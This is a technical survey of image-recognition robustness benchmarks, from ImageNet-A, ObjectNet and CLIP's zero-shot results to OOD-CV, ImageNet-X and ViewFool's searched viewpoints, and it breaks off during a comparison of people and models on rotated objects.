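# Image recognition benchmarks built after 2022 to challenge strong vision models

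## The earlier hard image sets and how web-scale pretraining caught up with them, 2019 to 2022

Image classification is the task of naming the main object in a picture. Since the early 2010s, researchers have mostly measured progress on it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household goods, with about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images used for reporting scores. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is an accepted label. An ordinary ImageNet classifier has one output for each class, and its first choice is the class with the largest output.

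In 2015 a research group announced that its network had beaten human accuracy on ImageNet. But networks of this kind made simple mistakes on new photographs, and in 2019 and 2020 several groups built test sets to measure these failures.

Most of these sets are out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier, meaning they differ systematically from its training images. Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training set. A pencil sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs but may be ordinary for one trained on pictures from all over the web. These sets often differ from ImageNet in a nuisance factor, a property of an image that can change without changing the object's class, such as pose, texture, background or weather. The gap is a model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images minus its accuracy on the harder set.

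### Five hard sets

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs misclassified by ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They chose 200 of the 1,000 classes, avoiding classes so similar that confusing them would be forgivable, and downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 examples of each particular confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and graduate students picked clear, single-class images from what remained. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, then to 1,452, then to 80. The finished set has 7,500 images. It was meant to test models without the photographs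 they can classify by a shortcut, such as identifying a cow from the green pasture around it.

ResNet-50 served as what later work calls a surrogate model, a model whose mistakes determine which images go into a test set. Its own score on ImageNet-A is close to zero by construction, so it is weak evidence of how hard the images are. DenseNet-121 is better evidence because it played no part in the selection and still reached only about 2%. The team estimated its graduate students' accuracy at about 90%.

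ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. ImageNet had deliberately excluded such renditions by instructing its annotators to accept only photographs, with no paintings or drawings. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected them mainly from Flickr, and crowd workers and then graduate students filtered the results. The set tests whether a model can still recognise an object without its natural texture, as people do easily with line drawings.

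ImageNet-Sketch is a plainer version of the same idea and covers all 1,000 classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and deleted irrelevant images by hand. They wanted 50 images per class, to match the size of the ImageNet validation set, and added flipped and rotated copies where a class fell short, so the 50,000 images are not all independent. The sketches have no colour and little texture, so a model has to rely on overall shape. AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning era on ImageNet in 2012, classified 12% of them correctly.

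For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowd workers take new photographs instead of collecting images from the web. The workers used a mobile app to photograph objects in their own homes, against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. The 50,000 photographs show 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that the shared classes contain 18,574 images and that the objects had to be common, movable and neither fragile nor dangerous. Barbu and colleagues wanted to measure how models generalise to specific manipulations, and did not want pictures "difficult for arbitrary reasons", a phrase from their paper quoted in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). ObjectNet has no training set, its licence forbids fine-tuning on the images, and each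 image has a thin red border so that people can recognise it if it turns up elsewhere.

The abstract of *ObjectNet* reports a 40 to 45% drop in performance relative to other benchmarks. It is less clear how much of this drop comes from rotation and viewpoint. ObjectNet's random backgrounds control for one bias but also add clutter. Its photographs often show several objects, while ImageNet photographs often show one isolated object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) raised the objection that models may fail on ObjectNet simply because they learned from individual objects.

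To build ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 algorithmic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, each at five levels of severity. The benchmark was meant to measure average performance under everyday image damage, rather than the worst case an attacker could devise. Because some corruptions are harder than others, models are scored relative to AlexNet. For each corruption, one adds up the model's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, times 100, is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, against 100 for AlexNet, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that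 corruption adds, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the model that upset these results. CLIP learned from 400 million internet images and their accompanying text instead of from ImageNet labels. It is an early example of a foundation vision model, which is pretrained on a very large, mostly web-collected image set and then used for many tasks. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. In each batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, training pulls the embedding of an image towards that of its own text and pushes it away from those of all the other texts.

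This is enough to make a classifier. Suppose the picture shows a teapot and the possible classes are teapot, coffeepot and lighthouse. The text encoder turns "A photo of a teapot." and the matching sentences for the other two classes into embeddings. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding of the same length. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and each sentence's, which is highest when the two point in the same direction. Suppose the similarities are 0.27 for teapot, 0.25 for coffeepot and 0.18 for lighthouse (invented numbers). CLIP multiplies them by a factor that it learned in training, at most 100, which here gives 27, 25 and 18. A softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides by the total, turns these into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.01%. CLIP answers teapot, the class with the highest similarity, and the image counts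 towards top-1 accuracy if teapot is an accepted label. On ImageNet the procedure is the same with 1,000 class names.

In zero-shot classification, a model chooses the class whose text description best matches the image, without training on the test set's classes. The wording of the description affects the score. For example, ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine, and the name alone doesn't distinguish them. Putting the class name into the sentence "A photo of a ..." raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 sentences added another 3.5.

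### The size of the catch-up

An ImageNet classifier with higher ImageNet accuracy usually does better on the hard sets too, in a fairly predictable way. A fair test of whether CLIP is different therefore compares it with an older network of the same ImageNet accuracy. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes such a pair, ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-L/14 (a large version of CLIP), as baselines for a study of zooming. The comparison leaves out ImageNet-C. Each gap below is a model's ImageNet score minus its score on the hard set.

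| Test set | Classes | ResNet-50, top-1 | CLIP ViT-L/14, top-1 | ResNet-50, gap | CLIP, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 75.75% | 75.03% | – | – |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | 0.21% | 71.28% | 75.5 points | 3.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | 200 | 35.39% | 87.74% | 40.4 points | −12.7 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | 22.91% | 58.23% | 52.8 points | 16.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 113 | 36.18% | 66.32% | 39.6 points | 8.7 points |

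The ImageNet-A row exaggerates the gain, since ResNet-50 was used to select the images. But the jump to 71% is real, because ViT-B/32, another ImageNet classifier in the study, was not used in the selection and still reaches only 9.64% on ImageNet-A, though it also scores 75.75% on ImageNet. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, an ImageNet classifier that also drew on a large outside image collection, did even better than CLIP. Radford and colleagues list it at 84.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 77.2% for their best CLIP model.

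Gaps measured against the full ImageNet are too small for every set with fewer classes, because picking one class out of 200 clearly different ones is easier than picking one out of 1,000 that include dozens of dog breeds. CLIP's negative gap on ImageNet-R therefore does not mean that it recognises embroidery better than photographs. When Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues used photographs of the same 200 classes as the baseline, ResNet-50 fell from 92.1% to 36.1%, a gap of 56 points rather than the 40 in the table. ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000 classes, so it is the cleanest comparison of the four, and CLIP still loses 17 points on it.

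Differences of a few points should not carry much weight. Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model, which takes higher-resolution images, scores 72.3% on ObjectNet, six points above the figure in the table. Using ObjectNet's own class names instead of ImageNet's gained them 2.3 points. Both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet also favour models that focus on the centre of the image.

None of these sets had reached saturation. A set is saturated when the best models score so close to its label ceiling that it no longer separates them. The label ceiling is the highest accuracy a perfect recogniser could score, given the set's wrong or incomplete labels, and it can be well below 100%. Still, most of the gap that had made these sets interesting had closed, although no one had designed a model to close it.

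### Better generalisation, or familiar images

CLIP may have caught up because it generalises better. A network trained on ImageNet can exploit any regularity in its images, including snow around shovels and wood behind nails, but such regularities do not hold elsewhere. Zero-shot CLIP has had no chance to learn patterns peculiar to ImageNet. Radford and colleagues tested the effect of learning them by fitting a simple linear classifier to CLIP's image features on the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. CLIP lost 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on the renditions of ImageNet-R. The one clear gain was on ImageNetV2, whose makers had closely copied ImageNet's collection procedure.

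This is good evidence that part of what a classifier learns from ImageNet is useful only on ImageNet. It is weaker evidence that CLIP copes with images unlike its training data, because the experiment does not show which of the seven sets are unlike that data.

The other reading is that the sets had stopped being out-of-distribution, because the web is full of similar kinds of image, such as cartoons, toys and sketches. Exact copies of test images are probably not the explanation, since a duplicate search found few and ObjectNet's photographs are newer than CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues themselves attributed CLIP's large gain on ImageNet-R to the amount of creative content it probably trained on. A year earlier, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled ImageNet-style images cut ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R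 only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures did help, but they did not credit the method, because Instagram has renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

The strongest evidence for this second reading comes from MNIST, an old and much easier set of handwritten digits. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no images like them. Zero-shot CLIP scored 88% on MNIST, less than logistic regression on raw pixels, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning. They wrote that it tries to avoid the problem by training on data varied enough to make everything "effectively in-distribution", an assumption they called naive.

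ObjectNet gives some support to both readings. MIT News remarked when the set came out that few people would think to share such photographs with their friends, so a teapot upside down on a bathroom floor ought to be much rarer on the web than a cartoon teapot. CLIP still closed more than three quarters of ResNet-50's gap on ObjectNet, which looks like generalisation, but it kept a gap of nearly nine points, as one would expect if familiarity matters. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the amount and variety of its training data and in its use of text instead of fixed labels, and the scores on the five older sets do not show how much each difference contributed.

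Separating them requires images with known changes or images of a kind not found on the web, and researchers began to build both. Low scores alone would not make such sets informative, because anyone can produce a low score by keeping the images that a given model gets wrong, as ImageNet-A had already shown. The questions for each newer set are therefore whether it restores a large gap for foundation vision models, what it shows about them that the older sets no longer show, and how long it lasts before the next generation of models catches up.

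## Photographs that change one factor at a time: OOD-CV and annotated ImageNet images, 2021 to 2023

An accuracy score on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet shows how often a model fails but not why. ObjectNet, for example, changes background, rotation and viewpoint together, so two models could both score 60% even if one struggles with objects seen from behind and the other with cluttered rooms. Their developers would need to fix different problems but couldn't learn that from the scores.

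Changing one nuisance factor at a time avoids this problem. A researcher measures accuracy on ordinary images, then on images that differ from the training images in only one respect, such as weather. The difference between the two scores shows how much unfamiliar weather reduces accuracy. ImageNet-C already does this for blur and noise, which a program can add to any photograph. But a simple filter cannot show a photographed car from another angle or give it a different body. Researchers can control pose exactly in a studio, but only for a limited number of objects, and the results may not carry over to ordinary scenes. Two groups therefore tried to separate the factors in real photographs, one by collecting new images and the other by labelling existing ones.

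### Building OOD-CV

In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) chose five factors: the object's shape, 3D pose (its orientation relative to the camera), texture and surroundings, and the weather. The training images come from PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs labelled with a class name, a box around each object and a 3D pose. They used ten of its twelve classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, sofa and train. They dropped bottle and television because they could not find enough unusual images of them.

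The team searched the web for class names combined with odd attributes, such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". They sorted the results by factor and threw out any image with no unusual factor or with more than one. For shape and pose, they could also split PASCAL3D+ so that the test shapes and poses did not occur in the training images. Three annotators then removed training images that looked too much like test images, since a snow scene left in the training set, for instance, would have made snow familiar to the model.

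Annotators recorded the pose in each new photograph by picking the most similar 3D computer model from a library, marking matching points on the object and aligning the two. At least two other annotators checked each result. This took about 15 minutes an image, or more than 650 hours for the 2,632 new photographs. The first version has 13,297 images, made up of these photographs, 8,532 training images and 2,133 ordinary test images.

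In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the set to 26,181 images. They added Chinese search terms on Baidu and raised the number of newly collected photographs to 7,983. The other 18,198 images come from PASCAL3D+, and 5,779 of these test a sixth factor, occlusion. The team made these occluded images by pasting cutouts of animals, plants and people from another dataset over the originals, covering 40 to 60% of the object and 20 to 40% of its surroundings.

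Both versions cover three tasks. In classification, the model names the object in an image cropped to the object's box, and is scored by top-1 accuracy. In detection, the model draws boxes around the objects in the full image and names them, and is scored by mean average precision, which rewards correct boxes and penalises false ones. In pose estimation, the model predicts the object's orientation, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 30 degrees of the true one.

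### Which factors hurt most

The table shows how many points each factor lowered a standard model's score on each task: ResNet-50 for classification, Faster R-CNN for detection and a ResNet-50 variant for pose estimation. Each drop is relative to that model's score on OOD-CV's ordinary test images, not on ImageNet.

| | Classification, version 1 | Classification, version 2 | Detection, version 1 | Detection, version 2 | Pose estimation |
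|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ordinary images | 85.2 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| Loss from shape | 12.0 | 15.2 | 11.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Loss from pose | 11.4 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 17.2 |
| Loss from texture | 9.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Loss from context | 6.5 | 18.8 | 37.0 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Loss from weather | 16.0 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| Loss from occlusion | – | 25.4 | – | 30.6 | 20.8 |

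Every factor lowers every score, and pasted-on occlusion has the largest effect in all three tasks where version 2 measures it. The order of the other factors depends on the task. Of the original five, unfamiliar surroundings hurt detection most in both versions, while new shapes and new poses hurt pose estimation most, as expected for a task about geometry. In version 1, unfamiliar surroundings cut Faster R-CNN's detection score by half.

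For classification, the two versions disagree. In version 1, weather lowers accuracy most and context least, from which Zhao and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies little on context and more on the overall gist of the image. In version 2, context lowers accuracy most and pose least. MobileNetV3, a smaller network, has the same two worst factors in the same order, losing 19.3 points to context and 17.2 to texture. The second paper still describes weather as the most harmful factor for classification, but its own figures contradict this. The researchers changed both the training settings and the test images, so it is unclear which caused the reversal, and neither ranking can yet be treated as an established property of ResNet-50.

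Cropping may also help explain the small loss from context in classification in version 1. The researchers cropped the classification images to the object's box, which removes most of the surroundings. Detectors received the whole image and lost 37 points.

Zhao and colleagues report rerunning all the experiments on the enlarged set, but the second paper gives exactly the same pose-estimation scores for the five original factors as the first. The two papers therefore provide only one piece of evidence on pose estimation.

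Real scenes often combine several changes, and both papers tested pairs. In version 1, a new pose alone lowered ResNet-50's score by 11.4 points and a new context alone by 6.5, but the two together lowered it by 24.5, more than the sum of 17.9. Zhao and colleagues concluded that factors amplify each other in all three tasks. Their figures support this for classification but much less for pose estimation, where changing shape and texture together caused a drop of 29.3 points, compared with 29.9 for the sum of their separate effects. Where factors do amplify each other, single-factor tests underestimate how badly a model will do on a photograph that is unusual in two ways.

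### Augmentation and architecture

Data augmentation means altering the training images so that a model learns to ignore the alterations. One popular method, AugMix, blends each image with heavily processed copies of itself. In version 1 it raised ResNet-50's average over the five factors by three points. Texture gained 5.9 points, context 3.9 and weather 6.0, while shape fell 0.2 and pose 0.5. Zhao and colleagues divided the factors into appearance (texture, context and weather) and geometry (shape and pose), and argued that augmentation helps only with appearance because it does not change an object's form. This is the paper's best example of a difference that an average would hide.

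Version 2 supports the division only in part. AugMix still raised accuracy by 3.0 points for weather and 1.7 for context, but it lowered accuracy by 0.5 for texture and barely changed it for shape and pose. Style transfer, which repaints the training images with artistic textures, lowered accuracy on every factor except texture. In detection, style transfer improved results by 1.5 points for shape and 1.2 for pose, although the paper describes augmentation as harmful to both in all its experiments. These methods seem to do little for geometry, and the results don't show that they reliably fix problems with appearance.

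Both papers also compared convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches, with transformers, which can relate distant patches directly. They found no difference in robustness between ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and Swin-T, a transformer. *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from a group that overlaps with the makers of OOD-CV, reports scores that suggest a difference.

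| Top-1 accuracy on OOD-CV | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 55.2% | 61.2% | 48.3% | 45.1% | 47.3% | 51.4% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 60.8% | 61.2% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 61.0% | 67.3% | 54.7% | 57.8% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 65.9% | 71.4% | 61.4% | 63.0% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
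| NOVUM (3D-aware) | 83.6% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 85.3% | 82.8% | 85.2% |

Here Swin-T beats ResNet-50 by almost 13 points. But ResNet-50 averages 51%, compared with 74% and 70% over the same five factors in the two OOD-CV papers. Jesslen and colleagues trained their baselines to predict both class and pose, which may explain part of the difference. Because ResNet-50's average varies by about 20 points between papers, a 13-point difference between two architectures is weak evidence about either of them.

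NOVUM has a larger lead. It represents each class as a box-shaped arrangement of about 1,100 points in 3D space, each with its own features, and classifies an image by matching local image features to these points. If something hides half of a bus, the wheels and windows that remain visible can still match. On a separate set with pasted-on occluders, NOVUM scored 88.3% and ResNet-50 scored 77.8% when 40 to 60% of the object was covered. With 60 to 80% covered, NOVUM scored 59.2% and ResNet-50 scored 45.2%.

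The OOD-CV papers argue that 3D-aware models help specifically with geometry. Their evidence is NeMo, an older 3D-aware model for pose estimation, which beat the ResNet-50 variant by 8.2 points on new shapes and 11.7 on new poses, but by about one point or less on texture, context and weather. The NOVUM results do not fit this pattern. Compared with Swin-T, the best baseline, NOVUM's classification gains were smallest for pose and shape and largest for texture. In pose estimation, NOVUM got only 24.8% of the images with new poses right, compared with 35.3% for NeMo and 50.5% for plain ResNet-50. These figures should be treated with caution because some averages in that table do not match the individual scores, but they appear to conflict with the claim that a 3D representation makes a model cope with unfamiliar poses.

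### Labelling the factors in ImageNet

For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people describe how each ImageNet validation image, and each of 12,000 training images, differs from a typical image of its class. This method covers every ImageNet class without collecting new photographs or searching for strange ones.

An annotator saw each image next to three prototypes, the images of the same class that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotator ticked every factor that differed from a list of sixteen, including pose, background, colour, pattern, texture, lighting, size in the frame, occlusion by an object or a person, and subcategory (an unusual breed or type), then described the main difference in words. A photograph of a cow in the sea, for example, might get ticks for background, pose and small size. Because most images had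 several ticks, the researchers used a language model to compare the written description with the ticked factors and kept the closest match as the image's top factor. After training the annotators and checking a subset with several reviewers, the researchers used one annotator per image.

The study uses an error ratio, which is a model's error rate on the images with a given top factor divided by its error rate on all images. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. One vision transformer in the study was 84% accurate, so its overall error rate was 16%. Its ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it got roughly a third of the images with each of these top factors wrong.

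Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and found that the factors ranked in much the same order of difficulty for all of them. Subcategory, texture, occlusion by an object, the presence of several objects and shape were hard, while pose, background, colour, pattern, lighting and partial views were comparatively easy. Models with more training data were more accurate on all the factors, but training methods designed to improve robustness brought no significant gain. Augmentation again had side effects. Training ResNet-50 with stronger colour changes made it more robust to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose. Random cropping improved performance on pose and partial views but reduced it on unusual subcategories.

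The consistency across models is impressive, but some of the ranking rests on few images. Occlusion by an object is the top factor for only 80 validation images and texture for 283, compared with 15,031 for pose. With 80 images and an error rate of about a third, the margin of sampling error is roughly ten percentage points either way. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that ImageNet's original labels are least accurate on the hard factors. If a picture shows a desk and a lamp and the only accepted label is "lamp", a model that correctly answers "desk" still adds to the error ratio for multiple objects.

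Pose is easy in this ranking and the mildest factor for classification in version 2 of OOD-CV, but these results don't show that pose matters little, because the two benchmarks measure different things. OOD-CV tests poses that the researchers removed from the training images, and is meant to show how models perform on variation absent from their training images. In ImageNet-X, a pose only has to differ from three prototypes, and ImageNet's training images contain plenty of similar variation, so the results show which ordinary variations still cause errors.

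### Whether a photograph can change in only one respect

Zhao and colleagues assume that each factor can vary independently. The ImageNet-X annotations suggest that this is rare in ordinary photographs. Annotators ticked pose for 39,862 of the 50,000 validation images and background for 35,467, so at least half of the images differ from their prototypes in both. Choosing a top factor for each image makes the data easier to analyse but doesn't remove the other differences.

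OOD-CV's filtering deals with this better, because people rejected images with more than one striking change, but they could only judge what they noticed. Snow on a road changes the weather, but also the background, the contrast and often the visible texture of the car. A bicycle under water is in a new context, but it also has a different colour and blurred edges. It is reasonable to say that only one change stands out to a person in such images, but less convincing to say that a network responds only to that change.

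The comparison between factors has a further weakness because each factor's photographs contain a different mix of classes. Version 1 has no chairs, dining tables or sofas in its weather set and only four buses in its context set. The enlarged version fills these gaps, but the mix is still uneven. Furniture makes up 51% of the texture images but 6% of the weather images, which include just 12 sofas. If chairs and sofas are easier to confuse than aeroplanes and trains, changes in texture will seem more harmful than they are. The share of furniture does not explain the rankings by itself, as the hardest set in version 1 had none. But nobody can subtract its effect without accuracy figures for each class within each factor.

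The set also has only ten classes, seven of vehicles and three of furniture, all rigid, so it cannot test recognition of animals, food or clothing. Random guessing scores about 10%, and a model can often pick out a bus among these classes from clues that would not separate it from a minibus or trolleybus in ImageNet. Adding classes would have made collection much harder, since the team could not find enough unusual bottles.

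Occlusion is the only factor in OOD-CV that researchers changed exactly. They did this by pasting cut-out objects onto photographs, so the resulting images are no longer natural. A cut-out dog floating over a train, for example, has unnatural edges and lighting, which may account for some of the 25-point loss.

### What "unseen" means after pretraining

In OOD-CV, an unseen pose or texture is one that the PASCAL3D+ training images lack. The classifiers had trained on ImageNet before the researchers fine-tuned them on PASCAL3D+, and the three annotators removed lookalikes only from the PASCAL3D+ set. ImageNet's training images may therefore include snow-covered cars or upturned chairs. Only the pose-estimation models started from random values, so the unseen poses and shapes were new to them.

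The organisers of a 2022 challenge on NICO, another set of photographs in unfamiliar contexts, banned all pretraining because they wanted the test data to be "totally unseen" (NICO-official, 2022, *NO external data (including ImageNet) can be used*). They retrained the top ten entrants' models to check that they had followed the rule. Zhang (2022), in *NICO Challenge*, reports that pretraining on ImageNet considerably biases the test scores.

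The OOD-CV challenge was less strict. A reply to wooks527 (2022), in *OOD-CV Challenge 2022 (Classification Track) Forum*, allowed the ImageNet training set but no other outside images. Another reply, to vvikash (2022), in *Constraint on phase-1 and phase-2 solutions*, mentions a ceiling on accuracy for ordinary images, presumably so that nobody could win just by building a better classifier overall. The winners still weakened the meaning of "unseen", because their models adjusted to the test conditions. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Image Classification Track*, pasted objects into other images during training and then adapted the model at test time. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), a different team from the makers of OOD-CV, also used test-time adaptation in *1st Place Solution for ECCV 2022 OOD-CV Challenge Object Detection Track*.

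The difficulty is greater for a foundation vision model, because OOD-CV's new photographs came from web searches and the model may have trained on the same files. The ECCV 2022 OOD workshop, which hosted the challenge, listed how web-scale models behave in rare scenarios as a question of interest, but neither OOD-CV paper tested such a model. The papers therefore do not show whether these photographs restore a large gap for models like CLIP.

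The set can still expose weaknesses in such models. If CLIP recognised ordinary cars but not cars in snow, that would be a weakness whatever its training data contained. Success on both would be as ambiguous as its scores on the older sets.

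## Unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects, 2022 to 2026

Given a 3D model of an office chair, a renderer can draw the chair from underneath or directly above, producing an image that even a network pretrained on much of the web has not trained on. This avoids one weakness of OOD-CV, whose photographs came from web searches and so may have been in a network's pretraining data. Rendering also gives researchers exact control over the pose.

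A model may score low on such images because it is bad at recognising chairs from below, or because the view does not show enough of the chair for anyone to recognise it. The same doubt arises when a fence or another animal hides most of a dog. Showing the images to people settles which explanation is right.

### Many angles, or the worst angles

The simpler way to find hard viewpoints is to record each object from many directions and count a model's errors. MIRO shows 120 objects in 12 classes from all sides. CO3D has about 18,600 objects in 50 classes but covers the angles less completely. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on the classes it shared with these sets. It scored 57.4% on MIRO and 64.7% on CO3D, compared with 85.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.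 The sets also differ from ImageNet in background and image quality, so viewpoint accounts for only part of the drop.

Showing the same object at different angles removes those other differences. Abbas and Deny (2023) did this with 37 networks, and *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) summarises their results. The networks did worst on objects turned 90 degrees from their usual position, whatever the axis. Training on rotated images helped when the object turned within the picture plane, like a photograph turned on a desk, but helped much less when it turned to show another side. The best open network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, misclassified 14.5% of random poses.

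Testing a model on a grid or random sample of viewing angles measures its average performance but can miss a narrow range where it nearly always fails, so other researchers search for those angles directly.

### How ViewFool searches

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, first built a digital copy of each object using a neural radiance field. This is a small network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, which is how strongly the point blocks light. To draw one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points and less to points behind other dense points. Training on 100 images from known camera positions adjusts the network until its pictures match them. It can then draw the object from new camera positions.

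Three rotation angles and three camera shifts describe a viewpoint. The researchers let the camera go all the way round the object but limited the other angles and the shifts to keep the object recognisable.

ViewFool then looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints instead of a single one. It describes the region by a bell curve for each of the six numbers, squashed to stay within the limits, and adjusts the centres and widths to maximise

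average classification loss + λ × entropy.

The loss is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The entropy is high when the viewpoints are spread out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without that term, the search would narrow to the single worst viewpoint it had found. That would be fragile, because nobody can place a real camera exactly and the digital copy is slightly wrong. With λ at 0.01, the spread of the first rotation angle grew from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees.

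ViewFool works out which way to move the camera by sampling viewpoints, because tracing the loss back through the renderer would need more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a 400-by-400-pixel picture. As an invented example, suppose the samples for the first angle are centred on 40 degrees. The program draws pictures from 30 and 50 degrees, finds a higher loss at 50, and moves the centre towards 50 degrees. The actual search samples 50 viewpoints at each of 100 steps and needs only the classifier's outputs.

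Dong and colleagues ran the search on 100 synthetic 3D objects from ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 19% of the natural views, 54% of random views within the limits and 89% of views from the regions that ViewFool found. It mistook a Granny Smith apple for a tennis ball and a traffic light for a mortarboard. It still misclassified 91 of the 100 objects when the images were rendered from the centre of each region using the original 3D models instead of the learned copies.

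The team also photographed eight physical objects to build the copies, then filmed each object from around its worst viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of them, including a toy-sized school bus that it mistook for a harmonica. It correctly classified every frame of the eighth object, an orange, which looks much the same from any side.

### ImageNet-V and ImageNet-V+

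ImageNet-V contains 10,000 images with white backgrounds, 100 for each of the 100 synthetic objects, drawn from the regions that ViewFool found with ResNet-50 as the surrogate model. Dong and colleagues tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, most of which scored between 70% and 80% on natural views of the same objects. The best score on ImageNet-V was 49.9%, from MAE ViT-H, a large vision transformer pretrained by filling in missing parts of images. Augmentation methods that help with blur and noise brought little benefit here.

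For ImageNet-V+, Ruan and colleagues enlarged the collection to 1,000 objects in 100 classes and about 100,000 images. They also replaced the single bell curve with a mixture of several, because a chair may be hard to recognise both from below and from directly above, and a single curve tends to cover only one of those regions. MAE ViT-H was again the best of 40 ImageNet classifiers, but it scored only 29.4% on this harder set.

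These scores do not estimate how often a classifier fails on an unusual view. In Ruan and colleagues' comparison, Swin-B, a transformer, failed on 20% of random viewpoints and 74% of those found by search, while ResNet-50 failed on 64% and 92%. The gap between the two networks was therefore 44 points on random viewpoints and 18 on searched ones. The random figures are more useful for choosing a warehouse camera, since parcels lie at all angles, while the searched figures matter more where a single predictable failure is dangerous.

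Ruan and colleagues also trained classifiers on searched views, repeating the search as the classifier improved. A ViT-B/16 transformer trained this way scored 75.5% on ImageNet-V+, far above the 40 ordinary classifiers. However, the training collection and ImageNet-V+ both have 1,000 objects in 100 classes, so many of the test objects may have been in the training data. The ResNet-50 results better show how much the training helps on other images. Accuracy rose from 9.0% to 59.6% on searched views in the team's own validation, from 28.2% to 39.0% on ImageNet-V, which has different objects, and only from 35.9% to 37.4% on the real photographs of ObjectNet. Most of what the network learned seems to be specific to rendered objects of this kind.

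A search can miss bad viewpoints, so an extended version of the paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds a form of guarantee. It averages a classifier's predictions over many small random changes of viewpoint and calculates how far the camera can move before the averaged prediction could change. The guarantee is statistical and covers only the averaged classifier applied to views of the digital copy, not the original classifier or the real object.

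Neither list of 40 classifiers includes a CLIP-type model. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) cites an earlier study, Omniview, which tested CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, and found that the robustness of vision-language models depends strongly on the viewpoints in their training data. This is consistent with the explanation that CLIP succeeds because it saw similar images in training.

### People and models on the same poses

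Ollikka and colleagues compared people directly with web-scale models. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object on a plain background, each in 180 random rotations, and used EfficientNet-L2 as a surrogate model to select the test images. For each object they kept an upright view, a rotated view that EfficientNet classified correctly and a rotated view that it misclassified. EfficientNet classified all 180 rotations correctly for six objects, so those objects have only two views each and the set has 147 images.

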